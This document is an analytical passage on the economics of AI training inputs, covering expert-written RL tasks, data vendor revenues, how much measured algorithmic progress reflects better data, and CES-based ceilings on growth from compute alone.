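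The evidence on transfer from academic subjects is mixed. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong transfer from math, code and science, and attributes it to the large amount of such material in pretraining data. If so, RL mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. But when Tan and colleagues trained models on math alone, the models improved only marginally at code and science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. One environment builder also told Barber and Denain that math tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others.

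Low transfer would make environments a serious bottleneck for automating the whole economy, because each unfamiliar kind of work would need its own environments. Most of these experiments probably overstate the problem, since they used small models trained in a single environment, while frontier developers train much larger models in many. Xi and colleagues got better overall results by training on a mixture of environments, and when they trained on environments one after another, the model forgot little of what it had learned earlier. Khatri and colleagues found that gains on their training distribution accompanied gains on other tests, but they did not study generalization fully.

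How well compute can replace environments therefore depends on the capability. For problems like those in training, a developer can reuse tasks many times and still benefit from more compute. For unfamiliar work, the same compute may add almost nothing until someone builds a suitable environment, and estimates of σ based only on familiar problems will be too high.

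## How should paid expert work enter the model?

To build an environment for unfamiliar work, a developer needs people who know that work. Software engineers can clone a hospital's record system, but a doctor has to decide what a good entry looks like. According to Kourabi and Patel, AI companies hire such specialists through contractor firms, usually for at least three months. The specialists design tasks, write reference solutions, specify how to score attempts, and sometimes do the scoring themselves.

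Scoring a model's work is often the hard part. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (硅星人Pro, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's article on data vendors, contrasts two office tasks. If a model enters invoices in an expense system, a program can check the amounts and dates. But if a boss asks for a trip to Shanghai next week "to see someone", the model has to work out who and when from emails and calendars, and no single check can settle whether it planned the trip well. Experts therefore write a rubric, a list of separate criteria. Some have 40 or 50 criteria, and a few have about 100.

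An expert's grade on one answer is useful mainly for training the model that wrote the answer. A rubric stays useful longer, because a grading model can apply it thousands of times. Demonstrations and tasks also stay useful, so most expert work is better modeled as adding to a stock of training material than as an input that one training run uses up.

### A stock that loses value

Cunningham and colleagues already treat data as a stock that accumulates. A version with expert labor and a loss term is

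dM/dt = v·H − δ·M.

M is the stock of useful training material, and dM/dt is how fast it grows. H is the number of expert hours that developers buy per year, and v is the useful material that each hour adds. The last term is the loss, and δ (delta) is the rate at which existing material stops being useful. M has no natural unit, but we can use the amount of material that one expert hour adds at some starting date, so that v begins at 1.

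The value of v depends on the quality of the work and on how many training items a developer can make from it. An hour spent on a task whose grader the model can trick adds nothing. 硅星人Pro reports that a buyer of 100,000 items might rework them into 300,000. That would triple v if the variants taught the model as much as the originals, which seems unlikely.

Material loses value mainly because models master it, so δ should be higher when capability grows faster. Different kinds of material lose value at different rates. Developers buy a cloned website once and reuse it for later models, but they have to keep increasing the difficulty of the tasks set in it. A task that no longer helps the leading developer may still help one with weaker models.

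If H, v and δ stay constant, the stock levels off at v·H/δ. If H is 10 million hours a year, v is 1 and the loss rate δ is 50% a year, the stock levels off at 20 million hours' worth of material. If faster progress raised the loss rate to 100%, the same hours would sustain half that stock. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published an estimate of δ.

The capability function then contains the stock instead of the hours:

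C = F(A·T, M),

where σ measures how easily effective compute can replace M. One consequence is a delay between hiring and capability. If developers doubled their expert hours, the stock would eventually double, but at a 50% loss rate it would be only 39% larger after a year.

A single M also hides which subjects the material covers. According to 硅星人Pro, a vendor that has delivered tasks for one branch of law has to find another branch before it can sell to the same customer again. There are many branches. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, one of the biggest vendors, matches public AI benchmarks to only 924 of the 18,797 tasks that make up US occupations. The figure covers tests, not training material, and Mercor sells both, but it gives some idea of how much work nobody has yet turned into tasks for AI.

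### What developers pay, and for what

AI companies don't publish their spending on experts. The best per-company figure is in ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a policy white paper, which cites *Time* magazine for an estimate that each leading AI company spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation. That category includes much simpler work than writing rubrics.

Vendors' revenue is better documented. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion in October 2026. Annualized revenue extrapolates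 the current pace to a full year, so a company growing this fast will take in much less over the calendar year.

Revenue estimates for Mercor's older rivals differ. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature, gives reported 2024 revenue of more than $1 billion for Surge AI and $870 million for Scale AI. A *Forbes* interview that 硅星人Pro cites put Surge at about $1.2 billion, and Kourabi and Patel put Scale above $1.4 billion. Several AI companies mostly stopped using Scale after Meta invested in it in 2025, to keep Meta from seeing what data they were buying.

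Valuations are a poor guide to spending because investors pay for expected growth. Osawa's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a company with just $30 million in orders.

| Vendor | Revenue | Valuation | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion annualized, October 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 | 7 |
| Surge AI | $1–1.2 billion, 2024 | $15 billion, under discussion in 2025 | 13–15 |
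| Scale AI | $0.87–1.4 billion, 2024 | Over $29 billion, 2025 | 21–33 |
| Osawa's Chinese company | $30 million in orders | $1 billion | 33 |

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Spending on environment software looks much smaller. Kourabi and Patel say that a cloned website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 500 would cost $10 million, though more elaborate software costs more.

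Pay varies widely. In 2025 Mercor offered industry experts up to $200 an hour, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, while Surge's platform for less specialized work paid around $30. TechCrunch put Mercor's workforce at tens of thousands of contractors. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (November 2026), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed a network of more than five million experts, but few of them can be working much. If contractors averaged $100 an hour, $410 million would buy 4.1 million hours in six months, the equivalent of about 4,000 full-time jobs, or about 8,000 at $50 an hour. Handshake AI, another vendor, employs about 800 experts full time, according to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026).

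Chinese developers spend less, though it is unclear how much less. *Forbes* reported that the six largest pay US data-labeling firms about $500 million a year. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that this estimate covers all labeling and came to *Forbes* from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Z Finance puts China's entire budget for core high-end data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million. Neither figure is firm, but they could both be right if much of the $500 million buys simpler work.

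Money spent on experts does not always reach experts. Z Finance describes an order for 100,000 legal, medical and programming items at 50 yuan each. After two layers of subcontractors took their cut, students did the work for 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The buyer inspected only 3% to 5% of the items, so the contractors did those carefully and generated the rest with scripts. In the accumulation equation, such an order adds a lot to spending and almost nothing to M.

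### What a small cost share implies

When a developer chooses its inputs well, an input's share of spending equals its output elasticity. OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. If it also spent $1 billion on annotation, annotation's share was about 10%. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* puts the cost of acquiring training data at $500 million a year, which OpenAI expected to fall. That would be about 5% of the 2025 training budget.

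If expert material has a 5% share, 10% more of it would raise the capability index by about 0.5%, while 10% more compute would raise it by about 9.5%. On this reading, experts are a minor input that a forecaster could leave out.

The share is doubtful, however, because payments to vendors don't include work done inside the company. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team, and people familiar with DeepSeek told 硅星人Pro that nine in ten DeepSeek researchers work on data. Epoch AI's breakdown of AI companies' spending counts such salaries as staffing and has no separate line for data. Cunningham and colleagues list how research spending is divided among people, data and compute as one of the biggest unknowns.

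The spending share can also be biased in the other direction and overstate the output elasticity. The cost-share rule needs the cost of using the stock for a year, which is the value it loses plus the interest on the money tied up in it. A company that is building up its stock spends more than that. With a 50% loss rate, 10% interest and a stock that doubles each year, spending is 150% of the stock's value and the cost of using it is 60%, so the spending share would overstate the elasticity by more than a factor of two.

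Even a correct share describes only today's mix of inputs. In a CES function, the cheapest mix satisfies

expert spending / compute spending = k · (price of material / price of compute)^(1−σ),

where k is a constant. Suppose the share is 5% now and compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. With σ at 0.5, the spending ratio rises by the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

| Elasticity of substitution | Experts' share now | Share after compute becomes ten times cheaper |
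|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.5% |

If operations per dollar grow at 40% a year, compounded continuously as in Davidson's example, and wages stay flat, a tenfold change takes just under six years. It takes less time if better algorithms count as cheaper compute, as they do when the function contains A·T. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a tenfold change would take about two years from algorithms alone, or about a year and a half with the improvement in chips included.

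A small share also does not make an input dispensable. Suppose expert material has a 5% share and a developer loses 90% of it. The capability index would fall by 11% under Cobb-Douglas and by 31% with σ at 0.5.

### The spending record

If σ is 0.5, compute getting cheaper by 40% a year should have raised the ratio of expert to compute spending by about half between 2024 and 2026. The limited data available suggest that the ratio fell.

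Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 imply that OpenAI spent around $6 billion on compute, of which $1.8 billion went to running models for users and the remaining $4 billion or so to research and training. The company planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, nearly eight times as much, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The data vendors Surge and Scale together took in $1.9 billion to $2.6 billion in 2024. If vendor revenue had grown as fast as that spending, it would be $14 billion to $20 billion in 2026. Mercor's annualized revenue was $3 billion in October, and Kourabi and Patel put Surge at around $1 billion in January. The other vendors and the in-house teams would have to account for at least another $10 billion, which is hard to believe.

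This comparison is between one developer's compute and the revenue of vendors that serve many developers, and the 2026 compute figure is only planned. More recent growth rates are also closer together. Mercor's annualized revenue quadrupled in ten months, while OpenAI's planned training budget for 2026 is about 3.6 times what it expected to spend in 2025. But Mercor grew partly by taking business that Scale lost, so its growth overstates the market's.

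If σ is above 1, the ratio should fall as compute gets cheaper, but the fall could also have other causes. Companies can order chips faster than they can find good specialists, and Palazzolo notes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that they have cut back on data vendors from time to time. AI tools may also have made expert material cheaper, which lowers experts' share when σ is below 1. Cheaper material can't explain the whole fall, because with σ at 0.5, an hour of expert time would have to produce about 36 times as much useful material as in 2024 for the ratio to have fallen to a quarter. Spending totals alone can't separate these causes, so the record gives reason to doubt the 14% projection but doesn't measure σ.

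### When models write the tasks

The projection treats v as fixed, but there is a good case that it is rising quickly, because models now do much of the work of making tasks. In programming, the process can be almost fully automatic. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started from 450,000 code changes from GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the system kept a task only if at least one of the program's tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks. SWE-smith, a related project, has models insert bugs into working code and keeps those that break a test. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub.

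These pipelines need fewer new expert hours partly because programmers had already published problems, solutions and tests for free. Lawyers and financial analysts leave no comparable record of why they changed a clause or queried a payment. In such fields, vendors combine human and AI labor. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* describes a process in which AI generates and labels the data and people critique the result. As of January 2026, people still wrote most rubrics, although some startups were trying to have models write them.

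Cheap synthetic data is easy to find, but its quality is uncertain. According to Z Finance, most small Chinese vendors sell synthetic data that cost them almost nothing to produce. Buyers have begun training models with and without each vendor's data and permanently dropping vendors whose data does not help. Human-written tasks can still be worth buying. EconoTimes reports that Mercor trained an open Alibaba Qwen model on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from 16% to 27%. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees reported, the training tasks would have cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. To find out how much of the gain required specialists, someone would have to train the same model on an equal number of AI-written tasks.

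AI help first enters the accumulation equation as a higher v. If AI does 80% of the work on each task, an expert hour produces five times as much material, and the material costs a fifth as much, ignoring the cost of running the AI. With σ at 0.5, the tenfold fall in the price of compute would then raise experts' share from 5% to 7%, rather than to the 14% expected without AI help. If v also rose tenfold, the share would stay at 5% whatever the value of σ. But as long as a fifth of the work needs a person, v cannot rise more than fivefold, however good the AI becomes at the rest.

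If AI could do that last fifth too, the labor term would disappear. Developers would make training material with compute, and effective compute alone would again be a reasonable index. This will probably happen field by field, since a model cannot grade legal advice, for example, until it can tell good advice from bad. Developers would then shift expert hours to the fields where models' judgment is still poor.

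Mercor's accounts give a rough idea of how far automation has gone. Foody reports that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, excluding contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. According to 茄子, Mercor expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If contractors remain the main direct cost, their share of revenue would fall from about two-thirds to less than half. Some of that fall would come from selling to different customers rather than from automation, and the forecast was made for investors. Even so, a company with good reason to expect heavy use of AI still plans to spend a large part of its revenue on human work in 2030.

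A higher v does not guarantee a larger stock, because the models that help write tasks also master them sooner. If v and δ both double, a given number of expert hours can sustain only the same stock as before.

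## How much measured algorithmic progress is better data?

In a forecast based on effective compute, any improvement from the experts, tasks and datasets that developers pay for appears as algorithmic efficiency (A). Researchers don't observe A directly, so they estimate how much models should have improved from extra training compute (T) alone and credit the rest to algorithms. Economists measure productivity the same way, as the growth in output left over after counting capital and labor, and call it the Solow residual.

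### What ends up in the residual

As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the usual assumption is that capability C equals A·T, so A is C/T. Suppose capability also depends on data quality Q, so the true relationship is C = A·T·Q. Suppose also that compute quadruples and data quality triples every year, but nobody discovers a better algorithm.

| Year | Compute | Data quality | True A | Capability | A measured as C/T |
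|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 144 | 9 |

An analyst who knows only compute and capability will conclude that algorithms are improving threefold a year. As with any missing input, the mistake becomes visible only when data stops improving at its earlier rate. If data quality stays at 9 in year 3, the analyst predicts a capability of 1,728, three times the true value of 576. The residual, C/T, also falls if compute and data are poor substitutes and data falls behind, as if algorithms had gotten worse.

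The residual also includes compute that analysts don't count. Anson Ho gives an example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. This looks like a more than thirtyfold efficiency gain because analysts usually count only DistilBERT's compute, even though DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT.

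### Estimates from 3x to 10x a year

The usual benchmark for pretraining comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for predicting standard test texts such as Wikipedia articles. They then fitted the Chinchilla scaling law with the numbers of parameters N and tokens D replaced by effective amounts that grow over time t:

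N_eff = N·e^(g_N·t) and D_eff = D·e^(g_D·t).

Training compute is proportional to N·D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate g_N + g_D. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew roughly 3x a year, or 22,000x between 2014 and 2023.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizons instead. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods hardly vary, and found that 1% more compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%. This gives

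growth of A = (growth of time horizon / 0.45) − growth of compute.

If, in round numbers, the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows at 119% a year, compounded continuously, and dividing by 0.45 gives about 264%. If compute quadruples each year, subtracting its 139% growth leaves 125%, or 3.5x a year, which matches Whitfill and colleagues' estimate.

Anson Ho's 2026 figure of 10x is a judgment based on a review of such studies, one of which got 6x, 10x or 20x depending on the method. Ho's 10x is meant to cover all stages of training, including RL.

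| Source | Training stages | Progress per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95% interval, updated data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All, though mostly pretraining in practice | 3.5x | 2x to 37x (95% interval) |
| Epoch AI | All | 10x | 2x to 50x (80% interval) |

The intervals are wide partly because developers rarely disclose training compute. Simpler methods can fail badly on so little data. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that difference over a year would give an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times. This uncertainty also matters for forecasts. In Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the rate of efficiency progress contributes more to the uncertainty about whether AI research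 could keep accelerating on fixed compute than all other parameters combined.

At 10x a year, algorithmic progress would have produced a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Anson Ho finds this hard to explain by algorithms alone, because the two models' designs are not that different. Two other explanations are that the data improved and that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs.

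### The case for data

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters should count data separately from algorithms. Millidge says that architectures and core training methods hardly changed from 2022 to 2024, while developers moved from barely filtered web pages toward synthetic text aimed at the tasks that benchmarks test. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, but Millidge thinks matching Qwen3's performance with data like Llama 2's would take many orders of magnitude more compute, even if the supply of that data were unlimited.

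Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth. Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test for it. If this is right, some measured progress is specific to tasks that resemble benchmarks, and forecasters should hesitate to apply it to other work. Millidge presents little detailed evidence. Millidge also counts RL and midtraining as real algorithmic advances that depend heavily on data.

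Ho and colleagues' results seem to support a different view, that better algorithms let models learn more from each token of data. Of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3, Ho and colleagues attribute 17% to gains in data efficiency, 2% to gains in parameter efficiency, and the rest to larger models and datasets. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think data will not become a bottleneck.

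But the breakdown can't distinguish between the two views. Effective data is the product of how much data there is, how good it is and how well algorithms use it. As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, the fit estimates only the combined rate at which quality and use improve. The split between data and parameters is also uncertain. Neither growth rate is statistically significant on its own, because the fit can raise one and lower the other with little effect on the total. Anson Ho now calls the split weak evidence, since small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the progress to parameters.

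Millidge proposed separating the effects of data and architecture by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) did something similar on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined seven open training recipes, one from each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations of training compute, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching to the newer recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute.

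The two gains overlap, however. Patel and Han's joint figure of 1.57x a year comes to about 15x over six years, well below the 44x that multiplying the separate gains of 12x and 3.7x would give. Data's share of the joint gain therefore depends on the order of counting. On a logarithmic scale, it is 92% if data is counted first and 52% if data is counted last.

This is good evidence for Millidge's claim in small models, but it may not hold at the frontier, where training runs in 2024 used about a million times as much compute. Patel and Han suspect that larger models benefit less from selective data, because strict filtering leaves so little text that developers would have to repeat it many times. Some recipe improvements also matter mainly because they keep very large runs from failing, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure. But the experiment left out synthetic text and new expert-written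 material, so it may have missed much of what data contributes to current models.

### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual innovations in small language models. Most gave less than a twofold gain. The largest change was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design most language models now use. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

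The gap widens because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose the reducible loss falls with compute T as T^(−a) for the old design and as T^(−b) for the new one, with b larger than a. If the old design uses compute T, the new design can reach the same loss with less compute, by a factor that grows as T^(1−a/b). If a is 80% of b, for example, this factor rises tenfold for every 100,000-fold increase in T.

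Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their curves to 2023 training runs and attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer and a 3.7-fold gain to Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data. Smaller innovations bring the total since 2012 to 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. At 10^16 operations, the total gain could be only about 20-fold.

Measured algorithmic progress can continue even if nobody invents anything. Suppose a developer trains a larger transformer every year with a fixed set of methods, including one that doubles efficiency at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. They would show no improvement relative to an ordinary transformer, because they would be exactly twice as efficient every year.

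The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the curves are extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The historical record doesn't settle the question, because when Ho and colleagues let the scaling exponents in their model change over time, it fitted nearly as well as the version with constant exponents.

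Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data. Their results also conflict less with Patel and Han's than they appear to from the headline numbers. Their comparison begins with LSTMs, while Patel and Han's begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Both found modest gains from later changes to the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues found that these changes hardly affected how quickly loss falls with compute. The transformer may well explain most of the progress since 2012, therefore, while data explains most of the progress since 2019.

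### When better algorithms stop helping

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what scale dependence could mean:

C = min(A, T)·T.

When A is smaller than T, this is the ordinary product A·T. When A is larger than T, capability is T², and better algorithms don't increase it until compute grows.

| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Capability if C = A·T | Capability if C = min(A, T)·T |
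|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the third row, a tenfold improvement in algorithms has no effect because the developer lacks the compute to use it. In the fourth row, compute rises tenfold and capability rises a hundredfold, because the added compute lets the developer use the better algorithms it already had. If A has never exceeded T, both formulas fit past data perfectly. They differ only when algorithms improve while compute stays fixed, which is the case that matters for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

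Cunningham and colleagues also offer a rival explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' finding. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a small training run, and they couldn't test methods for runs much larger than they could afford. If compute stopped growing, researchers, or AI systems doing research, might keep making progress by looking for different algorithms.

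One figure in the same paper fits this explanation. The training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year, far faster than the 1.5x a year that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to Gundlach and colleagues for small scales. Many people have worked on this particular problem because matching GPT-2 cheaply has become a popular challenge. The comparison is loose because training time can also fall when software uses chips more efficiently, even if the number of operations stays the same.

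### What this means for multiplying A by T

If the residual mostly reflects algorithms that save the same proportion of compute at every scale, a takeoff model can keep its formula. The growth rate of A would still be uncertain, but it would be clear what that rate means.

If much of the residual is data, a forecaster should move that part out of A and into the stock of training material, M, in C = F(A·T, M). Suppose measured progress is 3x a year and half of it, on a logarithmic scale, comes from data. Algorithms then improve by about 1.7x a year, and the rest depends on the supply of better data. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text is a one-time gain, whereas developers can keep adding to their post-training data. AI systems might speed up either kind of work. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many data improvements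 just by training models on different datasets. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

If the gains depend on scale, A is partly a function of T, so a forecaster can't vary the two independently. Suppose compute has grown 4x a year and measured efficiency 3x, so effective compute has grown 12x. If compute then stops growing, a model that treats the two as independent predicts that effective compute will still grow 3x a year, whereas under strict scale dependence it would stop growing too. Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through the research function, by assuming that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons.

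Scale dependence also undermines a common shortcut for estimating feedback in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues infer how strongly capability responds to algorithms from how strongly it responds to compute. This works only if algorithms and compute enter the production function as a simple product.

Recent progress is hard to attribute to scale alone. In February 2026, Anson Ho noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation.

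## What ceiling does the scarcest input set on growth?

If better data explains much of recent progress, forecasters need to know how much a developer could gain from extra compute if its data stopped improving. A CES function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 limits that gain to an amount that depends only on σ and on how the developer divides its spending among inputs.

### The most that one input can add

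In the earlier example with equal weights and σ = 0.5, the output from compute X and data Z is

Y = 2 / (1/X + 1/Z).

While data stays at 1, output can't exceed 2, however much compute (X) grows. Most of the gain comes early. Output is 1.5 when compute reaches 3, 1.8 when it reaches 9, and 1.98 when it reaches 99.

The same reasoning works for any σ below 1. The exponent ρ in the CES formula, which equals (σ−1)/σ, is then negative, so the compute term a·X^ρ vanishes as X grows. What remains is

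Y_max = (1/(1−a))^(σ/(1−σ)) · Z.

If the developer starts with one unit of each input and has chosen its inputs well, *a* is also compute's share of spending. The table shows the output a developer could reach with unlimited compute and no additional data, as a multiple of its starting output.

| Elasticity of substitution | Compute is 50% of spending | Compute is 95% of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
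| 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.76 | 9 | 13,000 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 500 billion |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

As σ approaches 1, the exponent σ/(1−σ) grows without bound and the ceiling disappears. At σ = 1, output is X^a · Z^(1−a), which keeps rising with X, but more and more slowly. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the compute term grows without limit. The ceiling is also much higher when the scarce input is a small part of the budget. Even at σ = 0.5, a developer that spends 5% on expert material could raise output twentyfold without buying any more of it.

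### When both inputs grow

Data is unlikely to stay fixed. Suppose instead that compute grows 4x a year and data 1.5x.

| Year | Compute | Data | Output, σ = 0.5 | Growth over the year, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.18x | 2.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 1.81x | 6 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 1.63x | 15 |
| 4 | 256 | 5.1 | 9.9 | 1.55x | 36 |
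| 5 | 1,024 | 7.6 | 15 | 1.52x | 88 |

At any moment, output grows at an average of the two inputs' growth rates, weighted by their output elasticities:

growth of Y = s · (growth of X) + (1−s) · (growth of Z).

Under Cobb-Douglas, the fast input's weight, s, stays at one half and output grows 2.45x every year. With σ at 0.5, s equals Z/(X+Z), which falls from 50% to 0.7% in five years, and output growth approaches the slow input's rate of 1.5x a year. If σ were above 1, the fast input would gain weight and output growth would approach its rate of 4x a year.

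Output can rise a lot even if its long-run growth rate is low, because the ceiling of 2Z rises with data. After ten years, output at σ = 0.5 is 115. It would be 58 if compute had grown only as fast as data, so the extra compute only doubles output. The slowdown also takes longer when σ is closer to 1. At σ = 0.76, the value the Chinchilla law implies for model size and data, output would reach 37 after five years and still be growing about 1.8x a year.

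### Stating a ceiling without units

A ceiling of 2 means little by itself, because squaring the capability index would turn it into 4. Forecasters can avoid this problem by stating the ceiling as an equal increase in all inputs. Doubling both compute and data also raises output from 1 to 2, so unlimited compute alone raises capability exactly as much as doubling both inputs. This remains true if the index is squared, since both changes then raise it to 4. Similarly, long-run growth of 1.5x means that capability improves as fast as it would if every input grew 1.5x a year.

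These ceilings can be roughly converted to benchmark scores. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates from Epoch AI that imply a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each doubling of training compute. If the other inputs grew in proportion to compute in the models behind those estimates, a ceiling of 2 corresponds to a gain of about 4.5 points over the starting level, and a ceiling of 20 to a gain of about 19 points.

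### O-rings and cost disease

The idea that one weak component can limit everything else is older than its use in AI. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, a product requires n tasks, and expected output is

E(y) = k^α · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · n · B.

Here k is capital, α sets how much capital matters, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Each q is the share of the product's full value that remains after one worker's mistakes. If ten workers each have a q of 95%, the product keeps about 60% of its value. If nine are perfect and the tenth has a q of 50%, the product keeps half. The firm can't fix this by hiring more people, because two mediocre workers can't replace one good one.

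In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, Jones (2010) describes this as the fixed-proportions case. That description fits the number of workers, since each task needs one. But output depends on the product of the workers' quality levels, as in Cobb-Douglas, and it has a ceiling only because quality (q) can't exceed 100%. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar example from AI, in which software that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can improve at most twofold.

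Kremer's model fits a single RL task quite well. The task needs a clear prompt, a working environment, a correct reference solution and a grader the model can't exploit. If each is right 90% of the time, about a third of the tasks are defective, and training on them longer doesn't fix them. But a developer can discard defective tasks and keep the rest, which limits the damage to the whole training set. Jones makes the same general point about economies, where complementarity often matters less than expected because firms find substitutes.

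The other source of the idea is William Baumol's 1967 paper *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* explains that Baumol divided the economy into a progressive sector, roughly manufacturing, where productivity grows quickly, and a non-progressive one, roughly services. Wages rise together in both, so services become steadily more expensive relative to goods. If people keep buying both, services take up a growing share of total spending, and growth in the whole economy slows toward the rate in services, a process economists call the cost disease.

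In the example with σ at 0.5, the cost disease would raise data's share of a developer's spending from 50% to over 99% in five years. In practice, data's share seems to have fallen, as the rough comparison with vendors' revenue suggested.

Oulton (2001) found in *Must the growth rate decline?* that Baumol's slowdown follows only if the industries with slow productivity growth make final products. If they supply other industries, overall productivity growth may rise. Training data is also an input to further production, but this removes the ceiling only if progress elsewhere makes the data more productive too. For example, an algorithm that triples what a model learns from both compute and data triples output, but the ceiling doesn't change if the algorithm triples only what the model learns from compute.

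### Automating goods and research

Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, GDP is a CES function of many tasks with σ below 1. Capital does the automated tasks and people do the rest. In one simulation, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks becomes automated each year. People end up with almost no tasks but still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the automated tasks have become cheap.

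Aghion and colleagues also apply the model to research. If machines can do only some research tasks, the output of new ideas eventually depends on the number of human researchers, however much capital there is. Automating a few more tasks gives a one-time gain but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, unless ideas already build on one another strongly enough to sustain growth. If σ were equal to 1, automating those tasks would raise the growth rate permanently. If σ were above 1, capital could replace researchers altogether, and growth would explode under fairly general conditions even without further automation. They consider this one reason to assume that σ is below 1.

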